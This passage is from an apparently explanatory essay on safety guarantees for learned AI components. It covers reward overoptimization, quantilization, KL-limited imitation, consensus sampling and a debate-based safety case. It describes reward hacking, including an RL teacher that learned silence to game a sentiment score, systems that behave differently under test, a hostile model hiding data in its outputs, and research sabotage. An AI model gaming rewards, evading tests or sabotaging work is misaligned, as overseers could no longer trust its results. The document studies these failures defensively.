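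Both rules treat answers with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative and subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, and the penalty is large. They tested this method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, and trained the second network only on GSM8K. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

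| Test set | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder test sets, selection worked best without the reward model's scores.

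The method needs the new assumption that the second network predicts badly wherever the reward model overrates an answer. Better training doesn't ensure this. A larger second network roughly halved the prediction error on GSM8K but lowered the final accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also predicted unusual answers too well. Their proof that the penalty helps covers only a simplified linear setting.

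### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers also use reward models to train language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* adjusts a language model to maximize its score from the reward model minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base policy. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to those that the reward model scores accurately.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely. They write the score as the true value plus an error and ask how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that if the scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as you like.

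To build such a policy, take all answers with errors above some large t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the base policy:

- For t = 1,000, that chance is one in a billion. Raising it to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and costs 0.15 nats.
- For t = 1,000,000, raising the chance to 1 in 100,000 adds as much and costs only 0.0003 nats.

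The second policy behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time, so its average true value is practically the same unless the true value is also heavy-tailed. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true value. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain in score would take about 10 nats for either value of t.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training.

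Best-of-N sampling can't exploit rare errors so cheaply. Raising a chance of one in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 10¹³, which takes at least that many samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the average score grows no faster than a power of log N. But the true reward can still suffer. Gui and colleagues show that if the true reward has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, the tail of the errors determines what happens as N grows:

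- With normally distributed errors, the average true reward approaches the best possible value.
- With exponential tails, it levels off somewhere above the base policy's average.
- With heavy tails, it falls back to the base policy's average.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimized policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided that the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit. For example, if both follow the same normal distribution with mean 0, an answer that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average, and each additional point of score adds half a point of true value.

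They measured the tails of two reward models' scores to see which theorem might apply. One model was built on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

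This is decent evidence that these two models did not have heavy tails in 2024. It doesn't apply to other reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Light tails alone are also not enough, because the favorable theorem needs the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice. Earlier experiments found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the true value, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors.

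They also give a counterexample in which the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all others are scored at their exact value. Every error is light-tailed and zero on average, but the highest scores come almost entirely from answers in the middle range with large positive errors. As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that reach it falls to 0, the same as for a random answer.

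If the errors vary most among the worst answers, Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling can even end up below random selection. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline sets in. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

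N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

In tests on mathematics and programming problems, six highly ranked reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but the scores for wrong answers often varied more.

Actual declines seem to be less common. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. In one of these, picking the program that a 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues had found no clear sign of heavy tails in a Starling model of the same size.

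### What each remedy requires

The 2δ bound requires a limit on the error for every option the optimizer can choose. Engineers can sometimes meet this requirement by reducing the number of options. For example, if a planner may choose only from 50 plans, experts can check the score of each one.

Best-of-N sampling with a fixed N, the top-1/M rule and the χ² method all limit how much more likely any answer can become than under the base policy, so a small average error under that policy bounds how far the returned answers fall short of their scores. Engineers can measure this error by testing on a fixed distribution. With M = 100 and an average error of 0.0001, the average shortfall is at most about 0.01.

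That bound doesn't show that the answers are good. If the base policy hardly ever gives a good answer, the scores may be accurate and low. A guarantee of quality also requires adequate coverage, which is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the best answers. (The base policy is usually a learned network too, which matters if it also serves as a safeguard.)

A KL penalty requires known tails and independent errors. Tests are a poor way to establish either, because the requirement concerns errors more extreme than any in the test data. In the formula from Yano and colleagues, a small mistake about the standard deviations can greatly change the result. If the means differ by 2, wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but at about 270,000 when they differ by 0.4.

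In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and select more cautiously when many answers score close to the maximum. The method avoided most of the decline in their experiments, but they warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The method also uses only the scores, not the errors. Gui and colleagues tried to predict harmful selection from another measure based only on scores, the spread of scores near the top, and it did worse than chance.

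Engineers can instead bound the tail by capping the score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps on a method that steers a language model toward high scores while it writes. Without a cap, strong steering raised the scores, but GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. With a tight cap, this decline in GPT-4's ratings didn't occur.

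A cap helps only if it is low enough for good answers to reach it. In the best-of-N example, a cap of 0.95 changes nothing, because the bad answer still has the highest score. With a cap of 0.8, about 11% of answers tie for first place. If the system picks among them at random, it returns the bad answer about 0.1% of the time, but it can no longer distinguish an answer worth 0.8 from one worth 0.9. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can be a serious drawback when extreme values are real. If a trading program's rewards are capped, for example, a huge loss counts no more than a moderate one.

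## Learned stand-ins for a trusted policy

The top-1/M rule and the KL penalty keep an optimizer close to its base policy. If people trust the base policy, both can also limit harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a careful office manager almost never does anything disastrous. An AI agent that picks high-scoring actions from among those the manager might plausibly take should be nearly as safe. But nobody has a formula for the manager's behavior, so engineers train a network to imitate it and use the network as the base policy in place of the manager's actual policy.

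### Quantilization

*Quantilization* is a method that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action is under the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. (The top-1/M rule approximates this with a finite number of samples and q = 1/M.)

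Quantilization raises the expected cost by at most a factor of 1/q. The proof has two steps:

1. The quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction by q and gives all other actions probability 0. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
2. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. If no cost is negative, making each action at most 1/q times as likely makes the sum at most 1/q times as large.

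The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however wrong the score is. If the manager's expected cost is 0.000001, a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 0.0001.

No other method has a better guarantee than the quantilizer for the same amount of optimization. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the base policy does, all of the cost might lie in that action, and the expected cost would then be t times as high. Among policies that keep t at or below 1/q for every action, the quantilizer has the highest average score. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that subtracting a penalty for improbable actions from the score doesn't work as well, because the maximum is then typically a single action, which might have an unlimited cost.

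The guarantee depends on no cost being negative. Suppose that 1% of the manager's actions have a hidden cost of 100 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 100. The manager's average hidden cost is 0, but a 0.01-quantilizer might pick only the harmful actions and have an average hidden cost of 100. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that if hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, plain imitation has a guarantee but no quantilizer with q below 1 does. If only hidden benefits are unlimited, a quantilizer has a guarantee, but either plain imitation or ordinary optimization has a better one.

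The factor also compounds across actions. An agent that quantilizes ten actions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires specifying a base policy for complete plans.

### Quantilizing an imitation

Now a network imitates the manager. The *total variation distance* δ between the two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Replacing the manager with the network can therefore raise the expected cost by at most δ times the maximum cost, and the bound becomes

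(cost + δ × maximum cost)/q.

With an expected cost of 0.000001, a maximum cost of 1, and q and δ both equal to 0.01, the bound rises from 0.0001 to about 1. The cost can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Suppose the manager takes one disastrous action with probability 0.000001, and the network assigns it a probability of just over 1% but otherwise behaves like the manager. If that action has the highest score, the 0.01-quantilizer always takes it.

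To bring the bound down to 0.001, δ must be below about 0.00001, which is hard to establish by testing. Even showing with 95% confidence that the network proposes a disastrous action less than once in 100,000 times takes about 300,000 samples with no disastrous action among them, and someone has to judge correctly whether each sampled action is disastrous.

The proof still works when δ is large, as long as the network never gives a harmful action much more probability than the manager does. If the network gives every harmful action at most twice the manager's probability, the bound only doubles, to 0.0002. Giving an action too little probability never increases the risk from that action, just as an estimate that is too short never makes the braking car crash.

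Replacing a trusted policy with a learned imitation can make the system less useful. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a person who can solve a Sudoku puzzle by a method the AI can't reproduce. The AI's imitation usually fills in the puzzle wrongly, so a quantilizer based on it will usually fail too.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. He recorded human play and trained networks to imitate only the top-scoring recordings. The quantilizers did better than ordinary optimizers on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better on the hopping task than a network that imitated all the recordings, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than such networks on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was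 the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Carey notes that the guarantee may not hold in such experiments, because the system has only samples from the base policy and approximates a quantilizer.

### A limit on KL divergence

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence from the base policy instead. A budget of 10 nats strongly limits events that the base policy makes extremely unlikely. If an event has base probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a policy that causes it with probability p has a divergence of about 1,000 × p nats, so p can be at most about 1%. A 0.01-quantilizer is much stricter, since it could raise the probability only to about e⁻⁹⁹⁵.

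Suppose the manager would cause this event with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the imitation assigns it probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Making the event certain then takes only 5 nats, which is within the 10-nat budget.

Such an error is easy to make because training limits the divergence in the wrong direction. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that imitation training makes KL(trusted‖imitation) small. This is an average over actions the trusted policy takes, so it penalizes the network for giving those actions too little probability. It hardly penalizes the network for giving a little probability to actions the trusted policy never takes. In the example, the e⁻⁵ adds only about 0.007 nats to the training loss.

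The safeguard needs KL(proposed‖trusted) to be small, where the proposed policy is the one that the optimizer finds. Knowing that both policies are close to the imitation isn't enough. Suppose the trusted policy never presses a certain button, and both the imitation and the proposed policy press it 0.5% of the time. Then:

- KL(trusted‖imitation) is 0.005 nats.
- KL(proposed‖imitation) is 0.
- KL(proposed‖trusted) is infinite, because the proposed policy sometimes does something that the trusted policy never does.

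Training also measures the imitator's error only in situations the trusted policy reaches. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that an imitator with a low error there may have a large error in situations its own actions lead to. An optimizer can even seek out such situations.

### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator doesn't solve the problem. Their imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could predict the trusted policy's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the observed actions well gain weight. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as a model of perfect learning from data.

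The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before, such as the first email from a new government agency. Once it happens, some policy achieves a nearly maximal expected score while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the score and the event, and not on how long the agent runs, how much data the imitator has, or how safe the trusted policy is.

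The proof builds the policy from the imitator's own hypotheses:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted policy. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then switches to pursuing a high score.
2. The variant needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the score and a target for how high the score should be. It therefore starts with at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the original program's weight.
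3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the variants of all the programs together hold at least 2 to the power of −Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least that fraction of the probability it has under the high-scoring policy.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most Δ bits, or about 0.69 × Δ nats, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

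If Δ were 10 bits, the variants would hold about a thousandth of the weight, and following them would incur a total penalty of at most 7 nats. Most of the penalty comes at the start. Once the agent has acted like the variants for a while, the imitator assigns high probability to the same behavior continuing, so further steps add almost nothing.

The agent can also copy the imitator without using any of its budget until something unprecedented happens, then use the whole budget. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that the clock keeps reaching new values, and some huge numbers, such as a trillion, have very short descriptions.

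The theorem doesn't show that a total budget of 10 nats is unsafe, because the variants must include code that searches for a high-scoring policy. Even 100 bytes of code would raise the limit to about 550 nats. But with a per-word budget of 0.01 nats, an agent can use 550 nats in 55,000 words, which a long-running agent might write in a day.

The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal scores are dangerous, which depends on errors in the score. It also describes an imitator that nobody can build, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is the main limitation of their negative results. They argue, however, that a problem with perfect learning should make people wary of increasingly careful learning systems.

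Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse. Even with a perfect imitation, a limit of 0.01 on that distance lets the optimizer move 1% of the probability to the highest-scoring action, whether or not the trusted policy would ever take it. A finite KL budget at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives probability 0.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

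Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model. In a simulated chat, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, wrote the student's. Another network rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, trained to predict human text.

A fixed penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) was hard to tune, so the researchers built an agent that could not exceed a total KL budget for each 256-token chat. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

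The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the rating network scored as a neutral 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the chat and so increased their reward. They used much of the 20 nats on the first few messages, and staying silent after that used very little. The agents with 10 nats sent some empty messages but couldn't keep the chat silent.

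GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of chats. The table shows how often it preferred the chat from the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error up to about 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

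Optimization made the teacher worse even with the 10-nat budget. Compared with shorter chats given the same total budget, 512-token chats had about the same share of empty messages at 10 nats and a larger share at 20, although their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

It is less certain whether the agent departed from human behavior by more than its budget. A policy that always does something can stay within 10 nats only if the base policy does it at least about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations collected for training has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't count. If Mixtral's training data included many blank dialogue templates, silence might have been an accurate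 imitation of the data.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behavior that people seldom show while incurring little penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that high-scoring policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whether or not it scores well. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure.

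### A pessimistic imitator

They propose fixing this by changing the imitator so that it never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a list of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

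Suppose three hypotheses about the office manager are equally plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the standard reply | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Forward the request | 10% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| Delete the customer database | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator averages the hypotheses and gives deletion a probability of 0.33%. An optimizer could then make deletion certain with a KL divergence of 5.7 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the minimum probability across the hypotheses. Deletion gets 0%, so an optimizer held to any finite KL divergence from this imitator can never delete. The minimums add up to 89%, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 11% of the time.

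The proof takes one line. If the true description of the person is on the list, the minimum for each action is at most the person's own probability. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any proposed policy

KL(proposed‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(proposed‖person).

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

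The same inequality restores quantilization's bound of cost/q, without δ. If a quantilizer takes the highest-scoring actions until their minimums add up to q, then divides those minimums by q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the person's policy.

Both guarantees assume that the imitator's list of hypotheses includes the true description of the person it imitates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true description is never removed from the list with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the imitator first gives to that description and α is a cutoff that the engineer chooses. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses on the list. If w is one in a million and α is a hundred times smaller, the probability is at least 99%. But nobody knows w, because nobody knows the true description, and a network or program may not be able to represent a real person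 exactly. If it can't, w is 0 and the theorem doesn't apply. They acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to assume the list includes the true description.

The proof also works under the weaker assumption that, for each harmful action, at least one hypothesis on the list gives it no more probability than the person would. The hypothesis can differ from action to action, and none has to be right about everything.

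### The cost of asking for help

Disagreement between hypotheses uses up the KL budget. If the hypotheses' minimum probabilities add up to 95% at every word, even the closest possible policy diverges from the imitator by 0.05 nats per word. A 200-word answer without any questions would then use 10.3 nats, exceeding a budget of 10. If the hypotheses disagree about everything, all the minimums are 0 and no policy is within any finite budget. The optimizer therefore needs permission to stop and ask, someone has to be available to answer, and waiting for the answer must be safe.

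Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. Specifically, the cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. This bound still allows an unlimited number of questions. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The proven limit on questions is also enormous. With ten possible actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 2 × 10³², so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any system will run. The imitator asked far fewer questions in a toy simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million hypotheses, which by design included the true description. It asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Three-eighths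 of the steps involved a request, so it asked a question on about 4% of requests.

In the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano argued that the imitator needs to ask a huge number of questions in some cases. If there are a million hypotheses and each wrong one disagrees with the truth at a different decision, each question eliminates only one, so the imitator may need to ask about a million questions. The variants in the proof about unprecedented events are hypotheses of this kind, because each predicts correctly until a particular event.

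Cohen replied that real data would eliminate many wrong hypotheses at once. He argued that the outcome ultimately depends on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have relative to the correct one. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for a simplified case in which that ratio largely determines the number of questions. If the harmful hypotheses have a total weight of at most 0.001 and the true one has a weight of at least 0.000001, the method needs roughly a thousand questions. Christiano thought a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more was quite possible, which would make the method useless, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio.

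Evan Hubinger objected that the main danger comes from the differences between ordinary network training and this kind of reasoning about hypotheses. Training usually produces one network, so there is no list of hypotheses to take a minimum over. Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody knows how to build a practical version, and have no experiments with one. Several separately trained networks could serve as the list, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, which would make the minimum wrong too.

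Even a perfect version couldn't make full use of an AI system's superhuman abilities, because its policy would stay close to what people might do. Cohen and colleagues expect it to perform somewhat better than people, but not as well as possible.

### Taking the minimum over a few models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to a short list of existing models. An engineer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

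1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, try again, up to R times in total. Then give no answer.

In each round, the probability of producing and accepting a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This is never more than its average probability under the s safe models, so after R rounds the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of those models. Suppose two safe models each give a harmful output a probability of one in a million, and a hostile third model always produces it. With s = 2 and R = 4, the algorithm returns that output with probability at most four in a million. With s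 = 1, the average is the minimum, as in the pessimistic imitator, but a single hostile model can then prevent any answer.

One test of this used three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and by R = 4 it always gave an answer. The test was easy because the hostile source gave its own picture probability 1 and everything else 0. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

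Kalai and colleagues replace the assumption that the truth is on the list with the assumption that s of the models are safe. This assumption is easier to state, but they offer no way to check it. The algorithm also rarely answers unless the safe models often assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. For long texts this overlap may be tiny, even between harmless models. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over repeated use. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the decision.

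## Testing whether an assumption already contains the conclusion

Consensus sampling assumes that s of the k models are safe. If s equals k, the assumption already contains the conclusion and the algorithm is pointless, because anyone who knows that all the models are safe can use any one of them. If only two of three models are safe, the conclusion still has to be proved and the algorithm is useful, because a model picked at random would be the unsafe one a third of the time.

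Six questions help a reviewer find out whether an assumption about a network supports a guarantee or merely restates it:

1. Does the conclusion follow from the assumption alone, whatever the specified part does?
2. What would the worst network that satisfies the assumption do?
3. Could a finite check refute the assumption?
4. Did engineers measure the network where the system will use it?
5. Would the assumption hold if the network behaved differently under test?
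6. Does the network affect the world only through the slot?

An assumption that fails one of these tests can still be true, but the proof then adds little to any reasons people already had for believing the conclusion.

### What the specified part contributes

We can answer the first question by changing the specified part and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The original car needs 25 metres to stop and brakes when the measured distance to the obstacle is 28 metres, so it never hits the obstacle if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres. If the controller instead braked at a measured 26 metres, the same network could delay braking until the car was 24 metres away, and the car would hit the obstacle at 4 metres per second. The conclusion therefore depends on the controller as well as the network, so the assumption passes this test.

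If an engineer instead assumes that the estimates are always good enough to prevent a crash, the car is safe with any threshold and any brakes, so the calculation of stopping distances contributes nothing.

Cryptographers have the same problem, because nearly all their security proofs assume that some computation is hard. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), imagines a cryptographer who designs a new scheme for signing messages and assumes that someone who has seen many of her signed messages still can't produce a new one. He asks whether this is weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015), recommend relying on assumptions that are independent of the scheme they support. The 2-metre limit is independent in this way, since a tester who had never heard of the braking rule could still check it.

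An assumption can pass this test without being logically weaker than the conclusion. Given the controller and the brakes, the weakest assumption that guarantees safety holds exactly when the car is safe. It isn't circular, because someone had to analyze the controller and the brakes to find it, and testers can check it with photographs and measured distances, without a car.

### The worst network allowed

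A proof covers every network that satisfies its assumption, so a reviewer should describe the worst one. Under the 2-metre limit, the worst network overestimates by 2 metres every time, and the car stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

Now suppose the assumption is that 99.9% of the estimates are within 2 metres of the truth. The worst network that satisfies this assumption produces two bad estimates in a row, at 28 and 26 metres, so the car doesn't brake until 24 metres and hits the obstacle. Real failures tend to cluster, so this can happen even if the network isn't malicious.

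### Refutation by a finite check

Li and colleagues counted a statement as an assumption only if some situation would satisfy it and some evidence could refute it. They left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

A single photograph with a measured distance can refute the 2-metre limit, but no finite number of tests can refute the claim that the network's error has some unstated bound, because the largest error observed is always finite.

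A probabilistic assumption can pass this test even though one failure doesn't refute it. If a network fails on at most 1 input in 1,000, the chance of ten or more failures in 1,000 independent trials is at most about one in nine million, so ten failures would be enough to reject the assumption.

Naor grades assumptions by how easily someone could show they are false. One of the highest-graded is that it is hard to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. Anyone who finds the primes can publish them, and everyone else can multiply them to check. But the assumption would be false even if only a small fraction of such products were easy to factor, and a single random number would probably not be one of them. Naor's challenge therefore lets the solver pick any number from a large random set. People who test networks for rare failures could similarly let an attacker choose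 the images.

The assumption at the other extreme is that for every program that produces a certain kind of number pair, another program produces the same pairs along with the secret exponent behind them. To refute it, someone would have to show that at least one such program has no counterpart that also produces the exponent. Naor couldn't place this assumption even in his weakest category of falsifiability. It is similarly hard to refute the claim that a network truly understands what a pedestrian is, because defenders of the claim can explain away any particular mistake.

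### Measurements from the wrong place

Suppose the braking car's network passes 3,000 independent tests, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.1%. The controller's decision to brake depends mainly on estimates made when the obstacle is 25 to 28 metres away. If only 30 of the test images show an obstacle in that range, the tests bound the failure rate there at only about 10%. If all 3,000 images came from that range, the 0.1% bound would apply there.

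Engineers can sometimes measure a network's error under one set of conditions and use the network under another, if the specified part of the system limits how much the two differ. The top-1/M rule limits this difference by restricting how far the returned answers can depart from the base policy. The learned imitation of the office manager fails the test if engineers measure its error only on the manager's own actions.

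Li and colleagues cite "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that connects the proof to the real machine. The assumption is that the data the model receives in use follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it, and statistical tests can refute this.

### Networks that behave differently under test

Test images may also differ from real ones in a way that the network can detect. Suppose engineers take every test image on a track with orange cones. A network that is accurate only on images with cones would pass every test but be inaccurate on roads without them. Training on images from the track could produce such a network by accident. A capable AI system might also recognize a test and change its behavior on purpose.

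Evidence that doesn't rely on the network's observed behavior avoids this problem. For example, certain weights in a learned proximal network are nonnegative, which anyone can check by reading them. A proof from a network verifier covers every input in a region, including inputs that were never tested.

When engineers can observe only the network's behavior, they can check a random sample of ordinary trips afterwards, for example by comparing its estimates with radar records. The network's input then contains no information about which frames will be checked. This check would still miss a network that behaves well until some event that hasn't happened yet.

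### The interface assumption

The proof also needs the *interface assumption* that the network affects the world only through the output it supplies to the slot. The braking car satisfies this assumption if the network runs on its own processor and sends one number every 0.1 seconds over a one-way link, and if the controller brakes whenever a number is late. A network could violate it by acting through a shared processor, files that other programs read, an internet connection, or people who act on what it writes.

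These routes matter more for an AI agent that can run code than for a network that estimates distances. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that tests people had assumed to be isolated were connected to real systems. A finite check can reveal such a mistake. Someone tries to reach outside systems from inside the environment before the test, and again after every change to the setup.

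### How often papers state assumptions about networks

A reviewer can apply these tests only to an assumption that someone has written down. The 104 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed contained 423 assumptions in support of 321 guarantees. The researchers coded them in three steps:

1. They marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and anything the paper said would happen if an assumption failed. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume".
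2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, such as sensing or timing, and tried to write it as a formula.
3. They grouped the labels into four broad categories.

They coded a sample of 10–20% twice to check for consistency.

Modeling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, which mainly concerned how a paper simplified the system and whether the simplified model was accurate. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Two labels covered network properties, regularity (such as a Lipschitz bound) and architecture, and each made up less than 6%. Li and colleagues also listed the elements needed to write the assumptions as formulas. Learned components made up about 39 of the 2,299 entries (1.7%).

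When a guarantee fails, readers therefore often can't tell whether the network was responsible. But the survey doesn't show how often a proof lacks an assumption it needs, and some of the systems presumably contain no network. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have counted more specific assumptions under their broad label for simplified models, and that researchers may have left some assumptions out because of page limits.

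One recommendation is that papers report figures such as Lipschitz bounds, calibration errors and limits on operating conditions, which testers could then try to refute. A Lipschitz bound alone would not be enough, because it doesn't limit the error of the worst network that satisfies it.

### A safety case based on debate

The same questions apply to arguments about much more capable systems. One example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The paper mainly considers the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting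 false results.

People may not be able to judge such an agent's work directly, so its developers would train it through debate. Two AI debaters argue about an answer, and a judge's decisions determine their rewards. The sketch relies on a version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

1. Alice answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
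2. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one claim to examine further. She earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of an error in Bob's estimates.
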